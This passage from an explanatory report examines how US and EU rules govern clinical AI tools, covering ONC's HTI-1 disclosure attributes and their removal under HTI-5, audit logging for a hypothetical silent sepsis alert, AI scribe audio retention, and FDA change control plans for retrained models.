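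This implies that a developer who supplied the missing information could pass. But the FDA gives no example of a large trained model that passes, and its three detailed examples of software that does are much simpler. One matches patients with kidney failure to treatment guidelines, another ranks cancer drugs by the results of clinical studies, and the third compares the age and daily step count of patients with chronic lung disease with those of similar people. In each case a doctor can trace the recommendation to a guideline, a study or a number of steps.

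Nobody can do that with a model that combines dozens of inputs in ways it learned from data. Suppose the record-software company discloses everything the FDA recommends and the alert gives a patient a score of 71. The nurse can check that the lactate result is from today and that the company tested the model on similar patients, and can see that a fast heart rate apparently raised the score most. But there is no way for the nurse to check whether 71 is the right score for those inputs. With good disclosure, a clinician can catch an outdated laboratory result or a model built for different patients, but will rarely catch a mistake in what the model learned.

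Disclosure can probably satisfy the FDA's version of the test when clinicians have time to think, but it doesn't make a complex model reviewable in the ordinary sense. This may matter less than it seems, because the statute aims to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software. A doctor can avoid that without understanding the model by reading the mammogram report and forming an opinion before looking at the suggestion, but one with forty reports to get through may accept every suggestion, however good the labelling.

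The test still gives developers a reason to disclose the basis of their software's recommendations, because they lose the exemption if they hide it. How strong this incentive is depends on how likely the FDA is to check. It is weakest for tools like the sepsis alert, which the FDA considers a device whatever the developer discloses.

### The 31 source attributes

ONC's certification rule avoided these difficulties because it applied whether or not a tool was a device. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, appeared on 9 January. Its decision-support requirements became a condition of certification for record software at the start of 2025.

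HTI-1 defined predictive tools broadly, with no threshold for risk. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for developers, quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The sepsis alert clearly meets this definition, but a reminder that someone wrote from a published guideline, such as a prompt to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, does not. ONC had a separate list of 13 attributes for such reminders and similar tools. Developers decided whether a tool counted as predictive, and ONC did not assess individual products.

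A company had to let authorised users read complete, current, plain-language entries on 31 source attributes for each predictive tool it supplied with its certified software. The attributes fall into nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the entries covered | Entries the company could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded its development, and what it produces | None |
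| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in decisions | None |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | None |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Criteria for the training data, demographic and social inputs, how representative the data were, and their relevance to the intended setting | None |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | None |
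| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, where and how, and how representative those data were | All 4 |
| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the training source and from outside it, and studies of patient outcomes | 3: both outside results, and outcome studies |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and the results in local data | 2: the local results |
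| Updates | 2 | How the developer updates the tool, and how often it corrects performance | Both |

A company could mark 11 of the 31 disclosure items as unavailable, including all results from tests on data from outside the source of the training data. The sepsis alert's developer could have complied in full while giving accuracy figures only for the hospitals whose patients' data it used to build the model. Such figures tend to be too favourable, as in the FDA's Disease X example.

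The regulation also didn't specify how to measure validity. The company could have reported that the alert catches 80 of every 100 sepsis cases at a given threshold. Or it could have reported only the area under the curve, a standard measure of the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. That measure doesn't depend on the threshold, so the hospital, which sends alerts at scores above 60, can't use it alone to work out how many cases it will miss or how many false alarms its nurses will get.

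The compulsory entries were still useful. If the alert's developer had trained it only on patients from two city teaching hospitals, it would have had to describe how it selected the training data and how relevant the data were to the places where it expected hospitals to use the tool. A small rural hospital that gets laboratory results twice a day could then see that the alert might work less well there. It could also find out whether the model used race as an input, which is hard to discover from outside.

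Companies had to make the entries available to "a limited set of identified users" chosen by each hospital, so access was narrower than the usual comparison with nutrition labels suggests. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, the entries could appear directly on screen or behind a link. The authorised users could also change and add entries, so a hospital that had tested the alert on its own patients could record its results beside the developer's.

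No independent party had to check that the entries were true. Under ONC's testing approach, the developer attested that its software met the decision-support criterion, and the certification body verified that the developer had made the attestation. A company could have faced consequences if someone noticed a false entry, but certification alone gave little reason to believe any particular figure.

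### The duty to manage risk

HTI-1 also required companies to apply risk management to every predictive tool they supplied. A company had to analyse possible harms relating to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and reduce the risks it found. It needed policies and controls that covered how it acquired, managed and used data. It also had to review these practices regularly and update them as necessary.

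Companies did much of this work internally, but ONC required them to publish summary information about it. The summary was the main information that researchers, patients and others who didn't work for a customer got from the two duties, because only authorised users could open the source attributes. The regulation set no minimum accuracy and no level of risk at which a company had to withdraw a tool. A company could meet the duty with a mediocre sepsis model if it had analysed the model's weaknesses and taken steps to mitigate them.

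### Tools from another company

Hospitals often run predictive tools that their record-software company didn't build. HTI-1 placed the duties on the company that supplied the tool as part of its certified product. If a record company licensed a sepsis model from a start-up and offered it as part of its own software, the record company had to complete the attributes and manage the risks. ONC reasoned that the company had taken responsibility for the tool by including it.

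If the hospital bought the same model directly from the start-up, the record company had no duty to describe it, even if the model used data from the record and showed its alerts on the record's screens. The start-up had no duty either, unless it sold certified software itself. The record company had to give the hospital a place to enter the attributes of outside tools, but nobody had to fill them in. ONC had proposed requiring the software to indicate when the attributes of another company's tool were unavailable, but later dropped the requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

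Nurses in two neighbouring hospitals could therefore have received the same alert from the same model, with 31 attributes filled in on the form at one hospital and the form left empty at the other. The gap also affected models that hospitals built themselves, though those hospitals at least had the information.

### What HTI-5 removes, and when

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop both duties. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It deregulates health record software generally, though Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC had significantly scaled back its proposal. The rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, noted that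 it delays decisions on information blocking, which means obstructing access to health data. The final rule kept the proposed cuts to AI disclosure. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk-management duty, and the obligation to keep both up to date.

The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three of its amendments, which start on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The decision-support change appears to take effect in December. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* tied it to the final rule's effective date while assigning some other changes to January, and Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026),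 gives 28 December as the end date for both duties.

HTI-1 applies in full until that date. The sepsis alert's developer must keep its attributes complete and current, continue its risk management and leave the summary public. If it releases a new version of the model on 15 December, it must also update any entries that the new version makes wrong, but it wouldn't have to do so for a January release.

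### The dispute over who read the attributes

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three main reasons for removing the source attributes: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most of the public comments on the source attributes opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal.

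The commenters have the better argument about who reads the attributes. HTI-1 never required companies to show them to every clinician, although Pennic describes a duty to display them "at the point of care". A hospital could restrict access to a few administrators and selected clinicians, so in many hospitals the nurse who received an alert may have been unable to open the card. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, the professional association for health-information managers, describes the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A hospital usually makes that judgement before it switches a tool on.

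Nonalgorithmic reports the claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards but gives no figure, and a figure alone wouldn't settle the dispute. A hospital committee might open the sepsis alert's card once before buying and once a year afterwards, while nurses respond to thousands of alerts without opening it. The rate of use would look negligible even if the committee had rejected two worse products because of what it read. More useful measures would be how often hospitals changed a decision because of the attributes, and how often companies marked the 11 optional entries as unavailable. If most companies left those entries empty, the attributes were much less valuable to committees than the commenters assumed.

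ONC has a stronger case on cost, but its estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, including the removal of 14 criteria, so it doesn't show how much the source attributes cost. According to Pennic, the figure is the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. Healthcare IT News reported that developers had complained for years about the work and tight deadlines that AI transparency involved. The EHR Association (2026), the trade association for record-software companies, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the attributes.

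ONC also expects lower barriers to entry to increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Removing the attributes is likely to have only a modest effect of this kind, because a new company had to build screens for them but had no entries to write if it supplied no predictive tools. Hospitals will also find it harder to choose well among competing sepsis alerts if they know less about each one.

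The argument about overlap is the weakest. The FDA asks for much of the same information, including the purpose, inputs, development data and validation results, but it doesn't review software that qualifies for the exemption. For those tools, its guidance advises developers on how to stay exempt. The nondiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and insurers, and a hospital trying to comply needs to know whether its tools use inputs such as race or sex. The source attributes supplied that information, so removing them makes the nondiscrimination rule harder to follow.

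ONC's argument would be stronger if the FDA acted on its guidance and treated sepsis alerts as devices. Developers would then have to seek authorisation, and hospitals would get device labelling. But hospitals can't make the FDA do this, and until it does, a company that relies on the exemption will have no duty under ONC's rules to describe its model.

### What a hospital can now obtain only by contract

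From 28 December, a hospital that wants the source attributes for software outside device review will have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. While the rule was still a proposal, *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, from the health software certifier Drummond Group, suggested that contracts and market demand might keep some of the dropped features in use. That is plausible for existing tools, since their makers have already built the screens and written the entries.

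Disclosure is less likely for new tools and new versions. A company that keeps its old model cards up but stops updating them could mislead customers more than one that takes them down. If a card describes version 3.1 of a sepsis model but the hospital is running version 3.2, a safety committee may rely on accuracy figures for software the hospital no longer uses. Contracts should therefore require companies to state the version and date on each card and to remove any card that is out of date.

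Hospitals with enough bargaining power can ask for more than HTI-1 ever gave them. For the sepsis alert, the most useful terms would be:

- test results from hospitals that did not supply training data, which the company could previously mark as unavailable
- the share of sepsis cases caught and the number of false alarms at the hospital's own threshold
- the company's risk analysis, and its plan for monitoring the model after installation
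- the same information about any outside model that the hospital runs through the record

A hospital would also want access to the alert's logs and permission to test the model on its own patients.

Hospitals have little bargaining power over the sepsis alert because it comes with the record software. A hospital that dislikes an X-ray company's answers can buy a rival's product, but changing its record system could take years, and the vendor knows this. The hospital can switch the alert off or buy another from a specialist company, but neither threat would probably worry a vendor whose main product is the record. Hospitals that signed contracts while HTI-1 was in force also had little reason to ask for information that the vendor already had to provide, and many may have to wait for renewal to add that requirement.

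A contract also benefits only the hospital that signs it. Researchers and patients will lose their right to see a summary of how the company manages risk, and a hospital that obtains the full analysis will probably have to keep it confidential.

Until 28 December, any hospital with certified software can open the entries for the tools its vendor supplies and save a dated copy. This takes almost no effort, and if one of the tools later performs badly, the hospital will have a record of what the developer claimed while the law still required disclosure.

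## Audit trails: what must be recorded and what the record can show

A saved copy of the sepsis alert's entries shows what the developer claimed about the model in general. Finding out what the alert did for a particular patient on a given night requires an audit trail.

Suppose a 67-year-old woman is recovering from surgery on an ordinary ward. At 02:15 the alert software scores her at 58, two points below the hospital's threshold, so nobody gets a message. At 05:40 a nurse finds her confused, with dangerously low blood pressure, and she goes to intensive care with sepsis. Her family wants to know why the software sent no message.

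### Working backwards from a silent alert

The investigator knows how the night ended and has to work back from there. The questions come in roughly this order:

1. What did staff do between 02:15 and 05:40, and why?
2. Who opened the patient's record in that time, and did they see the score?
3. Did the software display the score or try to send an alert?
4. What was the score, and what threshold was the hospital using?
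5. Which version of the model calculated it?
6. Which values did the model use, when did staff measure them, and when did they reach the model?

The audit trail can show whether the hospital or the developer has to explain what happened to a patient. If a manager raised the threshold from 50 to 60 the week before, the hospital has to justify that change. If the latest version of the model scores patients like this one lower than the previous version did, the developer has to explain why.

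A missing alert is harder to investigate than one a nurse ignored, which leaves a timestamped message. The score may have been too low, the program may have crashed, or a rule may have held the alert back. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, proposed a standard log format called MedLog and tried it at four sites in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. At an intensive care unit in Bern, 16.5% of the alarms from a model that predicts organ failure came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The team set a rule to withhold those alarms from doctors, so a new patient's score could cross the threshold without any doctor getting a message.

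A hospital that logs only its alerts will have no record of the 02:15 score, so the investigator won't be able to tell whether the program gave a score of 58 or never ran. The Vietnamese site, which monitored tetanus patients, had this kind of log and created a record only when the model's predicted probability passed 50%. Bern recorded every prediction, one every five minutes for each patient.

### One complete log entry

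A MedLog record has nine fields. Here is an invented entry for the 02:15 score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event number; start 14 May 2026, 02:15:04; end 02:15:05; no errors |
| Model | Sepsis model, version 3.2; link to its model card |
| User | Automatic job that runs every 15 minutes; no human request |
| Target | Identifiers for the patient and the hospital stay |
| Inputs | Heart rate 108, breathing rate 22, temperature 38.3°C and blood pressure 106/64, all from 01:50; lactate 1.6 mmol/L, from a sample at 13:40 the previous day |
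| Internal artifacts | Breathing rate and heart rate raised the score most; lactate lowered it most |
| Outputs | Score 58; threshold 60, in force since 9 January; score visible on the ward list; no alert, because the score was below the threshold |
| Outcomes (added later) | Emergency call 05:41; antibiotics 06:10; intensive care 06:50 |
| Feedback | None |

The software writes the first part of the record when a run starts, so a crash would leave an incomplete entry instead of a gap. It adds outcomes and feedback as they become available. None of the nine fields is specifically for the threshold or for whether an alert reached anyone, so this entry puts both under outputs. A hospital that adopts the format should make sure its version records both.

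The entry shows that the lactate result was more than twelve hours old, which gives the investigator a lead. The laboratory's log shows that it released a new result of 3.9 at 01:35. A failed connection kept that result out of the patient's record until 05:50, so the next 14 scores used the old value as well. If the developer has kept version 3.2 in working order, the investigator can rerun it with a lactate of 3.9. If the score comes out at, say, 71, the missing result explains why there was no alert. The family's questions should then go to whoever was responsible for the connection, and perhaps to the developer for letting the model use such an old value without a warning.

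The age of an input can matter as much as its value. In Bern, Noori and colleagues examined a model's predictions for patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. As the time since the last lactate test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they aren't worried. The researchers warned that clinicians might find a falling score reassuring when it only reflected old data. The model's developers had looked for this effect before deployment but found only a small one, partly because their analysis excluded times when key measurements were missing.

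The Bern team filled its MedLog records with pointers to the database instead of copies of the inputs, so that MedLog would fit into the existing system with few changes. This is sensible, but if the laboratory later corrects a result, the pointer may lead to the corrected figure, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model had used it. The log needs either the value itself or a pointer to a fixed copy.

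For the X-ray triage device, the entry would store an identifier for the image, since the file is too large to copy into every log. It would also need to record the image's place in the worklist when it arrived and each time the order changed. Otherwise nobody could tell later whether an unflagged image waited three hours because the device missed a pneumothorax or because the radiologist was busy.

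### What American rules require

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and the contractors that handle patient data for them to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. They must also review those records regularly. The rule is meant to protect patient data, for instance from an employee who looks up a neighbour's file. It doesn't list the events to record, and a hospital can comply without recording which model version produced a score.

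The government proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025, but the final rule has dropped off the current regulatory agenda and won't arrive before July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The rule addresses cybersecurity, so it would probably do little to explain a sepsis score.

ONC's certification criteria are more specific. The log must cover the events in a technical standard, ASTM E2147-18, which broadly means who did what to which patient's information and when. ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2025) also requires the log to record changes to users' privileges and the clock to follow a network time standard. Logging must be on by default, and users must be able to sort the entries. ONC dropped an earlier requirement to record how long each person had access, so a log that meets the criteria can show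 that a nurse opened a patient's record at 02:40 but need not show how long she had it open.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove all 13 of its privacy and security criteria, including the three on audit logs and reports. The lawyers Franco and Pitman (2026), in *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*, pointed out that buyers would then have to check for themselves that products could still support HIPAA's safeguards. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and the final HTI-5 rule kept all 13 criteria, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter. Pennic also reports that the rule preserved the basic privacy and security requirements.

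Gayed reports that small and rural hospitals were the most worried about losing the criteria, because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. The same reasoning supports a federal requirement to log AI outputs. ONC has never required certified software to record model versions or input times, and a rural hospital is no better able to negotiate for those than for tamper-proof access logs.

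According to Alabama HIMSS, a state chapter of the health-technology association, software certified for decision support must also meet several privacy and security criteria from January 2028, including those on tamper resistance and audit reports. Even if HTI-5 keeps that date, the criteria cover people's actions on health information, so they wouldn't fill the gap. Noori and colleagues write more generally that audit logs of health records "do not capture AI model usage". Some products do store each score in the patient's record, and an investigator may find the 58 there. Neither HIPAA nor certification requires the software to store the version and inputs with the score.

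FDA quality-system rules for medical devices, which since February 2026 have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, require the X-ray company to keep another set of records, covering its design work, the versions it releases and the complaints it receives. An FDA inspector can read these records, and they would help to show whether the company knew that version 2.1 missed small pneumothoraces. They normally don't cover what the device did with one image at one hospital. The sepsis alert's developer doesn't keep such records for the FDA, because it claims the exemption.

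### What the AI Act will add

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the developer's monitoring after sale, and let the hospital monitor the system in use.

The article lists minimum log contents, including the input data behind a match and the people who verified it, only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The developer of a medical device has to work out which events are "relevant". A reasonable developer would include the model version, inputs and output, since monitoring is hard without them. Another could argue that a daily count of flags and errors is enough. A harmonised standard on logging could settle this, but it is still in development.

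Under Article 19, developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on hospitals and other deployers. EU or national law can set a different period. If the X-ray device runs on the developer's servers, the hospital may control very little of the log, so its contract should give it a right to copies.

Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these start applying to devices in August 2028. If the Commission uses its power to limit developers' duties before then, it could reduce what the X-ray company has to log without changing the hospital's duty. The hospital can't keep entries that the device wasn't designed to record. The case for cutting Article 12 looks weak, though, because the EU Medical Device Regulation has no general logging duty to replace it.

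The table compares the three sets of rules with what the investigator needs.

| Evidence | Certified record software (US) | Device quality-system records (US) | AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opened the patient's record, and when | Required | Not covered | Not specified |
| Input values and their ages | No link to the model required | Not covered | Probably, but not specified |
| Model version behind a score | Not required | Versions released, not the one that ran | Probably, but not specified |
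| Threshold, score and delivery of an alert | Not required | Not covered | Depends on the developer's reading of "relevant" |
| Whether the score influenced anyone | Not covered | Occasionally, in a complaint | Not specified |

No automatic log can fill the last row. Suppose a doctor glanced at the ward list at 03:00, saw the number 58 and decided that the patient could wait until morning. The access log would show that the doctor opened the list, but not that the number was reassuring. A note written at the time might show this, but few doctors write notes when they haven't received an alert.

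### Keeping the record intact

Logs are weak evidence if the hospital or developer can change them without detection. Under ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025), certified software must be unable to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must detect whether anyone has altered the log. If the software allows logging to be switched off, only a limited set of users may do so.

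A common way to detect changes to an audit trail is to calculate a short code from each entry's contents and include it in the next entry. If someone later changes a 58 to a 61, the code for that entry no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating all the later codes, so some hospitals also send copies to a separate system that the same administrator can't edit. These measures detect only changes made after an entry is written, so the codes will still match if the software recorded the wrong lactate value to begin with.

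Unsynchronised clocks can also make the record misleading. Suppose that on another night the alert fires, and the messaging server logs it at 02:15. The health record shows that a nurse opened the patient's chart at 02:13 and did not open it again. She seems to have ignored the alert. But if the messaging server's clock was three minutes fast, the alert went out at 02:12, and she responded about a minute later. Certified record software has to synchronise its clock, but a separate messaging system may not be certified.

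### How long to keep it

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep certain security documentation for six years. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes raw logs, but many hospitals keep them for six years anyway. The AI Act's minimum is six months. If the hospital in the example had kept its logs for only that long, it could have deleted the 14 May entry by mid-November, and a family may take a year or more to find a lawyer. Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant evidence, but it may not realise that a silent alert is relevant until someone asks.

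Noori and colleagues suggest several ways to limit storage, such as collecting detailed traces only for a sample of cases or when something triggers them, and keeping summaries longer than details. These methods are reasonable for monitoring a model's average performance, but they work badly for a case like this one. A score below the threshold looks unimportant on the night, so a system that saves details only for high-risk events would discard the entry the family needs.

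Storage is a poor reason not to keep a simple model's records. The sepsis alert produces 96 scores per patient per day, or about 14 million a year in a hospital with 400 inpatients. At two kilobytes each, they would take up 28 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Storage can be a real constraint for images, audio and the long traces of generative systems, which take up much more space.

Privacy is a better reason to limit what is logged. A complete log duplicates much of the patient's medical data, and European data protection law doesn't allow hospitals to keep personal data longer than they need it. Hospitals can reduce the risk by storing pointers to the data instead of copies, limiting access by role and recording who reads the log. Noori and colleagues also propose keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record. That makes the data easier to protect, but a patient who asks for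 her record may not get the log or learn that it exists.

### Whether logs are enough to reconstruct a decision

The MedLog pilots are the best evidence so far that hospitals can collect such records on a large scale. The Bern site collected 223,840 records from 212 patients, and a New York hospital group collected over 2.9 million from a model that predicts missed appointments. The researchers found problems that earlier testing had missed, including the effect of old laboratory results. But they mostly looked for patterns across many records, which is easier than establishing what happened to one patient.

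Even good logs did not show whether alarms influenced doctors. In Bern, the chance of a new lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm and 60% in comparison periods. Doctors may have been responding to the alarm, or they may have noticed for themselves that the patient was getting worse. The researchers say the data can't distinguish the two. A single entry is unlikely to show whether an alarm influenced a particular doctor, given that 223,840 records couldn't show this on average.

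Rerunning the model, as the investigator did with the sepsis score, also works better for some tools than for others. In San Diego, the researchers logged a language model that answered questions about patients' notes for a report on sepsis care. When it answered the same question about the same patient several times, its answers on severe sepsis agreed 88.4% of the time on average. A hospital using a tool like that has to save the original answer, because a later run may give a different one.

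*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (November 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that makes a series of decisions and records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option. A reviewer can go through a missed diagnosis step by step, as doctors do at a morbidity and mortality conference, a hospital meeting about cases that went badly. The reviewer can't tell from the probabilities which findings the system relied on, so the paper suggests removing test results from the chart and seeing whether the decision changes. The evaluation used past cases, and the paper leaves open how clinicians would use the record and how much reviewing cases would cost.

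*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) proposes an audit that rates each of a system's decisions for validity and potential harm, based on the evidence available at the time. The audit is meant to detect unsafe steps that come before an acceptable diagnosis, such as first sending home a patient with a heart attack. A log that recorded only the final answer would omit those steps.

A more direct test would be to give independent investigators the logs from a few dozen disputed cases and check whether they agree on what happened and whether they are right. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that detailed logs can rule out some explanations, such as a crash or an outdated threshold, but to doubt that they can fully explain a clinician's decision.

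### AI scribes and the missing audio

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. The process can produce a recording, a transcript, a draft, a list of edits and a signed note. Many companies delete the recording within days or weeks, and some never store it.

Suppose the signed note reads "no chest pain". Two days later the patient has a heart attack, and he insists he mentioned the pain. The list of edits would show whether the doctor or the software wrote those words, but not whether they were true. The transcript doesn't help much, because the same software produced it, and speech recognition sometimes mishears words or adds ones nobody said. Once the audio is gone, nobody can check the note against the conversation. The doctor may have seen fifty people since and have only the note to rely on.

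Deleting the audio of a consultation may leave patients worse off than they were when most consultations went unrecorded, because in the past a person who had been in the room chose the words in the note. A doctor who skims a fluent AI draft is more likely to sign a mistake than to make one when writing the note from scratch, though how much more likely is uncertain.

Hospitals have good reasons not to keep scribe audio forever. People tell their doctors about affairs, drinking and relatives' illnesses, little of which belongs in a note, so a stolen recording would do more harm than a stolen summary. Some patients would say less if they knew the hospital would store every word for years. No general federal rule in the United States sets a period for keeping scribe audio, so the period usually depends on the hospital and its contract with the scribe company.

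A sensible compromise is to keep the audio for a month or two after the doctor signs, show the patient the note promptly, and suspend deletion if anyone disputes it. Before deleting the undisputed recordings, the hospital can have someone compare a random sample with the notes to estimate the error rate. It can keep the drafts and edits for much longer, since they are small and reveal little more than the note. This would settle the chest-pain dispute, but it wouldn't help a patient who learns two years later that the note left out an early symptom of cancer.

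### Evidence for and against clinicians

Lawyers for injured patients in the United States already ask for health record access logs, and courts have ordered hospitals to hand them over. Many clinicians dislike the idea of adding more detail to these logs. A manager could use them to rank nurses by response time, and a lawyer could pick out the one alert that a nurse dismissed on a night when she received sixty.

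In the Vietnamese pilot, Noori and colleagues examined one patient's alerts. A clinician had dismissed or was unsure about five alerts that came in the six hours before the patient's tetanus became severe. The same patient had 20 false alarms at other times. The clinician was evaluating alerts for the study, not treating the patient, so the answers didn't affect the patient's care. In court, hindsight would make those five responses look damning if the jury never heard about the 20 false alarms.

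A log can also clear people, as it would in the sepsis case. Without an entry for 02:15, the investigator would have only the access log, which shows that a nurse opened the patient's record at 02:40 and did nothing unusual. The 02:15 entry would show that she had no alert to respond to and that the newest laboratory result was stuck in a failed connection. She might still have to explain why she didn't notice that the patient was getting worse, but no one could accuse her of ignoring the software.

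Clinicians are already under surveillance. American rules require hospitals to log what staff do in the health record but require almost no record of what an AI model did, so when something goes wrong, most of the available evidence is about the staff. Recording the model's version, inputs, threshold and output corrects that imbalance and adds very little information about individual staff.

The objection is stronger against detailed tracking of people, such as recording how many seconds each nurse spends looking at a score. Those figures are easy to misread, since an experienced nurse may need only a glance, and staff who know they are being timed may learn to leave the screen open. Hospitals don't need these figures. When a hospital uses the log to judge someone's response to an alert, it should look at every alert that person received on the shift and consider only what was known at the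 time.

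## How updated models are approved and disclosed

The log entry for the silent sepsis alert included the model's version number, 3.2. Developers retrain their models when they collect more data, when hospitals buy new equipment or when accuracy falls, and each new version may fail on different patients than the previous one did.

Device law developed for products such as hip implants and infusion pumps, which are tested before they leave the factory and change little afterward. An engineer who changes a pump's battery can say which parts are different. Retraining a neural network on 20,000 extra images may change millions of its internal numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which patients the new version will get wrong, so the company has to test the whole model again. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on how to manage such updates, calls approval methods that assume an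 unchanging product insufficient for AI.

Most authorised devices use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A fixed model does not change while hospitals use it, but its developer can retrain it and release a new version.

### When a new version needs a new submission

In the United States, the developer of a 510(k) device must make a new submission before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or before a major change to its intended use. The test for devices with premarket approval is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

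The developer applies the test itself. If it decides that a change is too small to need a submission, it records the change in its own files, where the FDA may see it during an inspection. Correcting a spelling mistake on the X-ray device's screen clearly needs no submission. Retraining the model to read images from another manufacturer's scanners probably does, because the new version could do worse on images from the original scanners.

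Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median of 146 days from submission to authorisation for the radiology devices authorised in 2024. A company that submitted a new version every three months would finish the next one before the FDA had decided on the last. If the new version corrects a dangerous blind spot, patients have to wait about five months for it. The delay also tempts companies to decide that a change is too insignificant to need a new submission.

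### Predetermined change control plans

A company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with its device. The plan lists future changes to the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the company can later release those changes without a new submission.

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers 510(k) clearance and premarket approval, and the FDA also accepts plans for De Novo devices. By December 2024, it had authorised plans through all three routes, Healthcare Dive reported.

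The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance for AI-enabled devices dated 4 December, contains the details. The agency reissued it under the same title in August 2025, and that version (FDA, 2025) is current. The 2024 text cited the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (FDA Group, 2025) reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The procedure seems to remain in place, since *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), covers the same main topics. The agency also planned to finalise guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

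A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. These may improve accuracy, add new inputs such as another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a particular group within the patients it already covers, but they must stay within the device's intended use. The company also states how often it expects to update the model, whether software or people will do so, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

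The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who build the model. The company also commits to recording any failure it can't resolve and not releasing that change.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For instance, two changes that are harmless separately might together produce too many false alarms.

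One hypothetical example in the FDA's guidance closely resembles the X-ray triage device. A program flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, and its plan allows retraining to increase sensitivity and to support more X-ray machines. The company can release both changes without a submission. If it also trains the program to detect a pneumothorax, it needs a new submission because the plan didn't include that function, even though the new function is just as accurate. In another example, a company makes a change listed in its plan but checks the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. That change probably needs a new submission too.

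If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally considered "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can take action such as seizing it or seeking an injunction. Rewriting the plan usually also requires a new submission.

### A plan for the X-ray device

Suppose the imaging company wants the X-ray device to work with two more manufacturers' scanners. A short version of its plan might look like this.

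| Part | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model for fixed X-ray machines from two more manufacturers; staff start each retraining; every hospital gets the same version; no more than two releases a year |
| Modification protocol | Test on images that the development team has never seen, from old and new machines; release only if sensitivity is at least 90% and no patient subgroup falls more than 3 percentage points below the authorised version |
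| Impact assessment | Benefit: more hospitals can use the device. Risk: the model gets worse for patients or machines it already handles, which the subgroup limit should catch |

The company retrains the model as version 2.2, which performs well on the new scanners. The company then runs both versions on 500 pneumothorax images from machines the device already supports.

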